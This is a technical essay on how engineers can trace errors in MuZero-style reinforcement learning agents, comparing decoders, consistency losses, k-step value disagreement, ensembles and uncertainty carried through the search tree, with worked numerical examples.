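All these pictures come from agents trained to produce them. To check whether the decoder had changed how well the agents play, Guei and colleagues trained a second agent for each game with $\lambda_d = 0$.

| Game | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Go (Elo) | 1088.74 | 1000.00 |
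| Gomoku (Elo) | 1048.96 | 1000.00 |
| Breakout | 358.90 | 383.17 |
| Ms. Pacman | 4528.70 | 3732.80 |
| Pong | 19.65 | 20.07 |

They conclude that the decoder has no significant effect on overall performance. That seems doubtful for Ms. Pacman, where the score is 21% higher, and for Go, where a lead of 89 Elo points means winning about 62% of games. But the decoder may not have caused these differences. In a follow-up in Go with eight combinations of weights, ratings ranged from 919 to 1131 with no clear pattern, and half were below that of the agent without a decoder. With one trained agent per setting, a small real effect would be impossible to detect.

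The Atari agents without a decoder also kept the consistency loss, so the table compares two modified versions of MuZero and can't show how either differs from the original.

Even two agents with identical scores can make different errors. Suppose ten kinds of position are equally common in a game. One agent loses only from the first two kinds, another loses only from the last two, and each wins from the rest. Both win 80% of their games, but an engineer who traced the second agent's losses would learn nothing about the first's.

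In the Breakout follow-up, the highest-scoring agents had the worst decoded frames. The best score, 384, came from an agent with a decoder weight of 1, and an agent with a weight of 15 scored 382. At those weights the frames were mostly wrong. The frames were much better at weights of 25 and above, where scores with the consistency loss were about 359.

The higher weight may have produced clearer pictures by forcing more detail into the latent state, or simply by making the decoder learn faster. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, because $\lambda_d$ scales both the pressure on the encoder and dynamics function and the decoder's own learning.

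### How much the added losses change an agent

Other experiments show that these losses can greatly affect how well an agent plays. EfficientZero learns each Atari game from 100,000 steps, about two hours of play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, it averaged 1.94 over 26 games. Without the consistency loss, the average fell to 0.88 and the median fell from 1.09 to 0.34. Scores dropped in 21 games, stayed the same in one, and rose slightly in four. In Pong, the agent went from winning by 20 points to losing by 1.5.

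Reconstruction had a smaller effect when Hamrick and colleagues added it to MuZero. Final performance was about the same, although agents began improving sooner in every environment except Humanoid. In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a two-jointed pendulum, a variant that used search only to compute its learning targets earned reward only when trained with the reconstruction loss. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that the model trained without that loss was too poor to plan with. An engineer who added a decoder to look for this fault, and trained the model with the reconstruction loss, would have removed the fault before seeing any decoded images.

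Anand and colleagues tested three extra losses on Procgen, a set of 16 games with procedurally generated levels. Agents trained on 500 levels of each game and then played new levels. The contrastive loss trains the model to tell the right future encoding from wrong ones, and the self-predictive loss is close to EfficientZero's.

| Added loss | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.50 |
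| Reconstruction | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Contrastive | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Self-predictive | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The averages hide large changes in both directions. With the contrastive loss, the score on new levels rose from 0.17 to 0.94 in Plunder and fell from 0.77 to 0.29 in Dodgeball. Among agents with the same training score, those with an extra loss generally did better on new levels. So equal scores on familiar levels can hide errors that appear only on new ones. With a simulated robot arm, however, the extra losses gave no clear benefit on new tasks.

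An improvement like this doesn't prove that the dynamics function was at fault, because better latent states can help the heads directly, even without planning. Anand and colleagues also trained an agent that learned a five-step model but never searched with it. Reconstruction raised its score on new levels from 0.45 to 0.54, a gain at least as large as MuZero's.

More recent results are just as mixed. *Discrete Codebook World Models for Continuous Control* (2025) found that reconstruction harmed performance on simulated control tasks, while *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models* (2026) found that a robot policy improved more when its world model had a decoder. The second paper suggests, but didn't test, that planning benefits from compact latent states and policy learning from richer ones, which would explain why LeWorldModel planned better without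 a decoder.

Agents also don't seem to need a decoder to play well. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) matched the decoder-based agent Dreamer on the survival game Crafter, where earlier decoder-free versions had done worse. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) reports better results than Dreamer on navigation tasks that require memory. The main reason to train a decoder may therefore be the images it produces.

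The effect of consistency losses also varies. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) found such a loss crucial in some environments and harmful in others. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) argues that methods like EfficientZero depend critically on data augmentation, meaning small random changes to the training images, to stop all latent states from becoming alike. EfficientZero's own results support a weaker claim. Removing augmentation lowered the score in six of eight games and raised it in the other two, and in most of the eight the agent still did far better than without the consistency loss. Anand and colleagues used no augmentation.

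A lower latent error can be a bad sign. *VPFlow* compared its value-based training with training that matches predicted latent states to encoded ones. Matching cut the latent error by a factor of between ten and a hundred million, but the success rate didn't improve on any of four datasets, and on one it fell from 79% to zero. The latent states had collapsed, and the size of a latent error depends on their scale. Anyone comparing latent errors between two models should at least divide each model's error by how far apart that model's encoded states are.

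When outcomes are random, even a perfectly trained consistency loss can also introduce value errors. In the gamble between W (worth 10, with probability 0.7) and L (worth 0), suppose the encoder outputs 1 for W and −1 for L. A consistency loss based on squared distance pushes the unrolled state to the average, 0.4. A value head that computes $5 + 5z$ then correctly predicts 7, but one that outputs 10 for any positive number and 0 otherwise predicts 10. According to Voelcker and colleagues, avoiding this error in general requires the value to be a weighted sum of the latent numbers plus a constant.

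### Stopping the decoder's gradient

A stop-gradient between the latent state and the decoder keeps reconstruction training from changing the agent. The decoder still learns, but its loss no longer affects the encoder or the dynamics function. The decoder is then a large probe, with the same strengths and weaknesses as other probes on frozen states.

Anand and colleagues used such a decoder on ordinary MuZero and compared the pictures with those from an agent trained to reconstruct. In Chaser, a maze game with enemies, ordinary MuZero's latent states gave the character's exact position only at the current step, while those of the agent with the reconstruction loss still gave it five steps ahead. Yet both agents scored 0.24 on new levels. If the objection is right, we would expect to find agents like these, with the same score but visibly different models.

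Some of the difference may come from the decoders' training losses. The stop-gradient decoder was trained only on the average pixel error, while the other also had the penalty for the worst pixel, which makes pictures sharper.

In a similar experiment, Ye and colleagues froze two trained EfficientZero agents, one with the consistency loss and one without, and fitted a decoder to each. Both decoders recovered the current frame well, but only the one for the agent trained with the consistency loss produced recognisable frames from unrolled states. Ye and colleagues attribute the other decoder's failure to a shift between the encoder's latent states and those of the dynamics function. If so, the unrolled states may still contain the information, encoded differently. Fitting a separate decoder at each unroll depth would help to check this.

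Training the model with a decoder makes errors easier to trace, but in a modified agent rather than the one that failed. If people will use the modified agent, this doesn't matter, and training with a decoder is the better option. Otherwise the stop-gradient decoder should come first. Its results are less clear, but whatever it finds is at least present in the agent that failed.

### A test for shared failures

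An engineer can measure whether a decoder agent can substitute for an ordinary one. None of the studies above ran the test proposed below.

1. Train several ordinary agents and several with the decoder, changing only the random seed within each group.
2. Collect a fixed set of starting states from the play of both groups, so that neither has the advantage of familiar positions.
3. Give every agent the same action sequences from those states, and compare its predicted rewards with the simulator's. For values, play on from each state with the agent's own policy, because that is the policy whose value the head predicts.
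4. Mark the states where each agent's error is large, and note its sign. Count how many of these states each pair of agents shares.

Two training runs of the same algorithm won't make identical mistakes, so we can't fairly expect a decoder agent to match an ordinary one perfectly. Pairs of ordinary agents therefore provide the baseline.

Suppose there are 1,000 states and every agent has a large error in 100 of them:

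| Pair | Shared failures |
|---|---|
| Expected by chance | 10 |
| Two ordinary agents | 60 |
| Two decoder agents | 60 |
| One ordinary, one decoder | 25 |

All the agents fail equally often, and their scores might be the same, but adding the decoder has changed where most of the failures occur. If the last row were also about 60, the decoder agent would be as useful as a second ordinary agent for studying an ordinary agent's errors. If two ordinary agents shared only 15, no other training run could be used to explain a particular agent's mistakes, with or without a decoder.

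Two agents can fail on the same state for different reasons. One may misjudge it because its dynamics function stops encoding the ball, and the other because its value head doesn't use the information about the ball. When both agents get a state wrong, the engineer can check the ordinary agent for the fault that the decoder revealed. For example, if the decoder agent stops encoding the ball at the third dynamics step and the ordinary agent has the same fault, a stop-gradient decoder or a probe for the ball should fail at that step in the ordinary agent too.

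## What can be attributed when no simulator of the environment is available?

An engineer can't return a real robot or a live market to an earlier moment and try the action that the agent rejected, so the only evidence comes from recorded trajectories and the agent itself. The recordings support most of the earlier tests for actions that the agent took, but not for branches that its search rejected. Signals from inside the agent cover those branches, but they usually show only that something is wrong, not which component is at fault.

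### What recordings can check

For actions the agent took, the engineer can compare the model's predicted rewards with the real rewards in a recording. The recording also contains the later observations, which the engineer can re-encode to calculate the dynamics part of an error without a simulator.

Values are harder to check because a recorded return is a single sample. In the gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.7 and otherwise nothing, the correct value is 7, but every recorded return is 10 or 0, so the engineer has to average returns over many similar states. With 100 of them, the average has a standard error of about 0.46, which is small enough to reveal an error of 2 in the predicted value but not an error of 0.3. The returns also reflect the policy the agent followed when they were recorded. If the agent has improved since, its predictions should be higher than the old returns.

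### What recordings can't check

A search with 50 simulations adds up to 50 nodes to the tree, and the agent then follows one path. If the tree contains the next four actions the agent took, we can check four of those nodes against the recording. Some of the other nodes have no real outcome, such as the Gomoku positions that Guei and colleagues found beyond the end of the game.

The unchecked nodes are also the ones most likely to be wrong, since He and colleagues found larger errors for unlikely actions. *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues, 2021) points out that MuZero's loss doesn't cover these nodes either, so training doesn't correct an error on a rejected branch and the test doesn't detect it.

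Recordings also give a biased picture of the errors. Suppose three actions are each worth 5, and the model predicts 6, 5 and 4. The agent takes the action predicted at 6 and receives 5, so the recording shows an overestimate of 1, although the three errors average zero. The underestimate never appears, and an underestimate for turning right at the junction wouldn't either.

Some randomness in the agent's choices helps. If the search visits three actions 40, 9 and 1 times, and the agent picks among them in proportion to visits, it takes the second 18% of the time and the third 2%. An agent that always takes the most visited action would provide no evidence about the other two.

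The problem is worse for agents that learn only from recordings. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes MuZero Unplugged, which applies tree search with a learned model to recorded trajectories. An agent that trains on a fixed set of recordings can't discover an overestimate by acting on it, as an agent that plays can, so its search may keep favouring a branch that would fail in reality.

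### Comparing values at different depths

The agent's own predictions offer another check. The k-step model value adds up $k$ predicted rewards and the predicted value of the unrolled state that follows:

$$\hat{v}^k = \sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\gamma^i u_t^i + \gamma^k v_t^k$$

With $k = 0$, this is the value head's output at the encoded state. The actions come from the policy whose value the head is supposed to predict.

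If the model and the value head were both right, the $k$-step value would be the same for every $k$, because by the Bellman equation the value at the end equals one more expected reward plus the discounted value after it. So if two $k$-step values differ, at least one of the predictions in them must be wrong.

This argument applies to averages over the policy's actions. A policy that chooses with equal probability between actions worth 5 and 8 has a value of 6.5. Unrolling only the better action gives 8, so the two values differ by 1.5 even if every prediction is right.

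On a single path, the difference between neighbouring k-step values is

$$\hat{v}^{k+1} - \hat{v}^k = \gamma^k\left(u_t^k + \gamma v_t^{k+1} - v_t^k\right)$$

This shows at what depth two successive predictions conflict. Here is an example without discounting, for a policy that always picks the same actions:

| $k$ | Predicted rewards | Value at the end | k-step value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 6 | 6 |
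| 1 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

The conflict appears at the second step. At least four different faults would produce these numbers:

- The second latent state is fine and its true value is 3, but the value head misreads it as 0.5.
- The second application of the dynamics function lost information, and 0.5 is the right value for the damaged state.
- The second reward should be 4.5, so the reward output is wrong.
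- The correct value at the start is 3.5, and the agent overvalues both the starting state and the next one by 2.5.

In the last case, the two values that agree are the wrong ones, so a majority vote would be misleading. If the agent took these actions, the recording can rule out some explanations. In a deterministic environment, a recorded second reward of 2 rules out an error in the reward output. If the re-encoded state then gets a value of 3, and recorded returns confirm it, the fault lies in the unrolled state or in how the value head evaluates it. On a rejected branch, all four explanations remain possible. Disagreement between k-step values therefore reveals an error and its rough location, but doesn't identify the faulty component.

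Agreement among the k-step values is weaker evidence than disagreement. If the rewards and transitions are right but the value head is too high by 10 everywhere, the k-step value is too high by $10\gamma^k$. With MuZero's Atari discount of 0.997, that error falls only from 10 to 9.85 over five steps, so the values nearly agree.

Comparing k-step values also misses the error in the claim-or-fold example. The value is 7 both before the gamble and in the latent state after it. A policy head that has learned the recorded frequencies gives claiming a probability of 0.7, and the model predicts 10 for claiming and 0 for folding, for an average of 7. All three k-step values therefore agree, but the search will still overestimate the gamble.

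### How well the disagreement signal works

*Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Filos, Vértes et al., 2021) tested the standard deviation of the k-step values as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that comes from a lack of data. The first experiment used data from 500 steps of random movement in a 5×5 grid, excluding every transition into or out of the top left cell. The standard deviation was higher in that cell than in the cells with data.

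They then trained Muesli, a relative of MuZero with the same kind of model, on five Procgen games for 100 million frames. They measured the disagreement over one to five dynamics steps, with three random seeds. The disagreement was always low on the training levels and higher on new ones. With more training levels, disagreement on new levels fell and scores there improved. Sampling 100 action sequences per state gave nearly the same results as sampling one.

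This is good evidence that the signal responds to unfamiliar situations. It is weaker evidence that it can trace individual errors, because the experiment compares averages over whole sets of levels and doesn't show how often a state with high disagreement has a wrong value. Filos and colleagues had also added fixed random networks to the agent's reward and value heads to make the predictions differ more in unfamiliar states, so an unmodified MuZero might give a weaker signal.

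The disagreement also helped with exploration. In a simulated walking task where the researchers set all rewards below 0.3 to zero, Dreamer scored 570 out of 1,000. A version that planned with the average of the k-step values scored 690, and one that also sought out disagreement scored 1,000. An ensemble of separate value functions did about as well, at 980, but needed more parameters. These scores are averages of three runs.

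Averaging the k-step values can also improve predictions. In a small version of Breakout, a planning agent scored 13.8 when it learned from one-step values, 4.2 with five-step values and 22.0 with the average. Errors at different depths apparently partly cancel, so an agent that uses the average may play well even when its separate predictions conflict.

### Training the disagreement away

The true model and the true values are consistent with each other, so it seems natural to train the learned ones to be consistent as well. Farquhar and colleagues did this by adding a loss on imagined paths:

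$$L = \left(u_t^k + \gamma v_t^{k+1} - v_t^k\right)^2$$

The bracket is the same as in the difference between neighbouring k-step values, so this loss directly reduces the signal.

An agent can bring the loss to zero by predicting no reward and no value anywhere, so it still needs the ordinary losses on real data. Even then, the results depend on which side of the equation training adjusts. Adjusting both sides worked poorly, and Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the model drifted towards such trivial solutions. The best version holds the reward and the later value fixed, and adjusts the earlier value and the dynamics steps that lead to it. It learned faster than the baseline in five of six environments and modestly improved the median score across 57 Atari games, so engineers have good reason to use it even though it makes diagnosis harder.

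Suppose the true value is 6 and the three k-step values are 6, 6 and 3.5. On its own, the best version lowers the value after one step from 5 to 2.5, to match the predictions that follow it, and then lowers the starting value to 3.5. All three k-step values now agree on the wrong value, 3.5. The ordinary losses would pull the values back in states that the agent visits, but not on a branch that it never takes.

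Self-consistency training can also spread an error from one component to another. Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the initial reward model in small random environments. As the noise grew, the benefit of self-consistency shrank faster than that of Dyna, an older method that adjusts only the values to fit the model. A bad reward model can damage only the values under Dyna, but under self-consistency it can also damage the dynamics function, which then damages the values further. An engineer might therefore find a faulty dynamics function without realising that the error began in the reward model.

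Disagreement between the value function and the model may still be informative when an agent is trained for consistency. Dreamer's value function learns only from imagined paths, which pushes it towards agreement with the model, yet the remaining disagreement still helped it explore. Low disagreement in such an agent is little reassurance, though, and the engineer should rely more on recorded rewards and returns.

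### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same data from different random starting weights. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introductory text, measures their disagreement as the average squared distance from the mean prediction:

$$\text{disagreement} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\lVert \hat{f}_m - \bar{f} \rVert^2$$

For MuZero, $\hat{f}_m$ must be a predicted reward or value, because separately trained agents can represent the same position with different latent states, as the two corridor agents do.

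Methods that learn from a fixed set of recordings often use disagreement as a penalty. *World Models* (2026), a survey, reports that MOPO subtracts a multiple of the uncertainty from each imagined reward, so the agent avoids states where the model is unreliable. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) contrasts this with MOBILE, which measures how much uncertainty about the next state changes the Bellman target. MOBILE's penalty fits a value-equivalent model better. In the squirrel's grid world, uncertainty about the cloud would raise a penalty based on the next state but not one based on values.

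An ensemble can also help to name a component if the engineer varies one component at a time. Suppose an agent has one encoder, two dynamics functions and two value heads, and training covers all four combinations. For a state three steps deep in the tree, they predict:

| | Value head A | Value head B |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics function 1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Dynamics function 2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

Changing the dynamics function moves the prediction by about 3, while changing the value head moves it by at most 0.2. The data evidently leave the dynamics function uncertain here. Both value heads could still have learned the same mistake, and any fault in the encoder would affect all four combinations.

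The main weakness of ensembles is that they can't detect an error that the objective teaches every member. In the claim-or-fold example, every recorded claim yielded 10, so every model learns to predict 10 and no disagreement reveals the error. Ensembles can detect missing data. At the junction, the models have no data about turning right, so their different starting weights will probably produce different predictions and reveal the problem.

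Better predictions from an ensemble don't guarantee safer plans either. *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) compared several models on a simulated navigation task, with 50 episodes for each of four seeds. The ensemble's prediction error over ten steps averaged 0.90, versus 1.47 for a single learned model. But 38% of the ensemble's episodes ended in a collision, versus 14% for the single model. All the models' uncertainty estimates were well calibrated by standard tests, so bad calibration doesn't explain the difference.

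Uncertainty estimates can be too low or too high. *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compared estimates from learned models with reference values from a hand-coded model. With regression trees, sampling methods often underestimated uncertainty, so the planner relied on the model when it shouldn't have. With neural networks, the paper's own, more cautious method overestimated uncertainty, and planning benefited less from the method.

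Other methods avoid training several complete models. *Puzzle it Out* (2026) compares two ways of predicting the next state and reward, and uses less imagined data where they disagree. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) draws several futures from one stochastic model and measures how much their latent states vary. Even a perfect model's samples can differ when the environment is random, as they should for the gamble between winning and losing. MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so repeated runs with the same actions would not vary.

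### Carrying uncertainty through the tree

A single uncertainty estimate at the root doesn't show which part of the search it comes from. Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, store two estimates at each new node, one for the predicted reward and one for the predicted value. During backup, the search adds them up along the path. If the errors are independent, the variance of a return after $T$ steps is

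$$\text{Var}(\nu) = \sum_{j=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{2j}\,\text{Var}(u^j) + \gamma^{2T}\,\text{Var}(v^T)$$

If a path has standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2 for its two rewards and 0.5 for the value at the end, the variance without discounting is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.30, and 83% of it comes from the final value. An engineer can see which node contributes most of the variance and whether the uncertain prediction is a reward or a value. But the uncertainty in a value may come from the latent state given to the value head, so this breakdown is not enough to conclude that the value head is at fault.

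All simulations use the same networks, so the errors in their returns may be correlated. Oren and colleagues therefore average the standard deviations of the returns, which gives an upper bound on the standard deviation of the average return. If the path above has a standard deviation of 0.55 and another has 0.25, the bound is 0.40. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation of the average would be about 0.30.

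To encourage exploration, the search adds a multiple of this uncertainty to the value of each action. Oren and colleagues suggest subtracting it instead when an agent learns from recordings, but their experiments test exploration. They used Deep Sea, a grid in which only one sequence of moves reaches the reward. The table gives the average number of steps an agent took to first reach the reward on a 40×40 grid, counting only successful runs.

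| Model | Uncertainty carried through the search | Uncertainty added after the search |
|---|---|---|
| True model | 10,539 (94% of runs) | 22,801 (91%) |
| MuZero's learned model | 14,339 (100%) | 29,945 (57%) |
| Model trained to reconstruct the state | 15,241 (95%) | 22,497 (85%) |

Ordinary agents never found the reward in 20 runs with any of the three models. Carrying uncertainty through the search tree improves the estimate, at least for exploration.

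However, the result for MuZero's model depended on a simulator. While the agent planned in latent space, the true environment model ran the same actions to track the real state. The search then looked up how often the agent had tried each action in that state, and treated rarely tried actions as uncertain. The value uncertainty came from an extra head that read the latent states, but an engineer who has only recordings could not run the check for unfamiliar actions.

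The agent with the reconstructed state instead used random network distillation, which trains one network to copy the outputs of a second, fixed network on observed states and actions. The copy is poor on unfamiliar inputs, so a large copying error marks a prediction as uncertain. This works without a simulator, but only because the model predicts something close to the real state, which an ordinary MuZero model doesn't.

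The search in *A Bayesian Approach to Online Planning* (2024) uses the spread of an ensemble of value networks and assumes a known model of the environment. Because the dynamics function is not learned, the uncertainty must come from the value estimates. This attribution is possible only because the method has a simulator, which is unavailable in the setting considered here.

A novelty detector applied to MuZero's latent states would miss some errors. If the encoder doesn't preserve whether the agent holds the key, a new situation with the key can produce the same latent state as a familiar one without it. The detector's uncertainty would then be low even though the predicted value is wrong.
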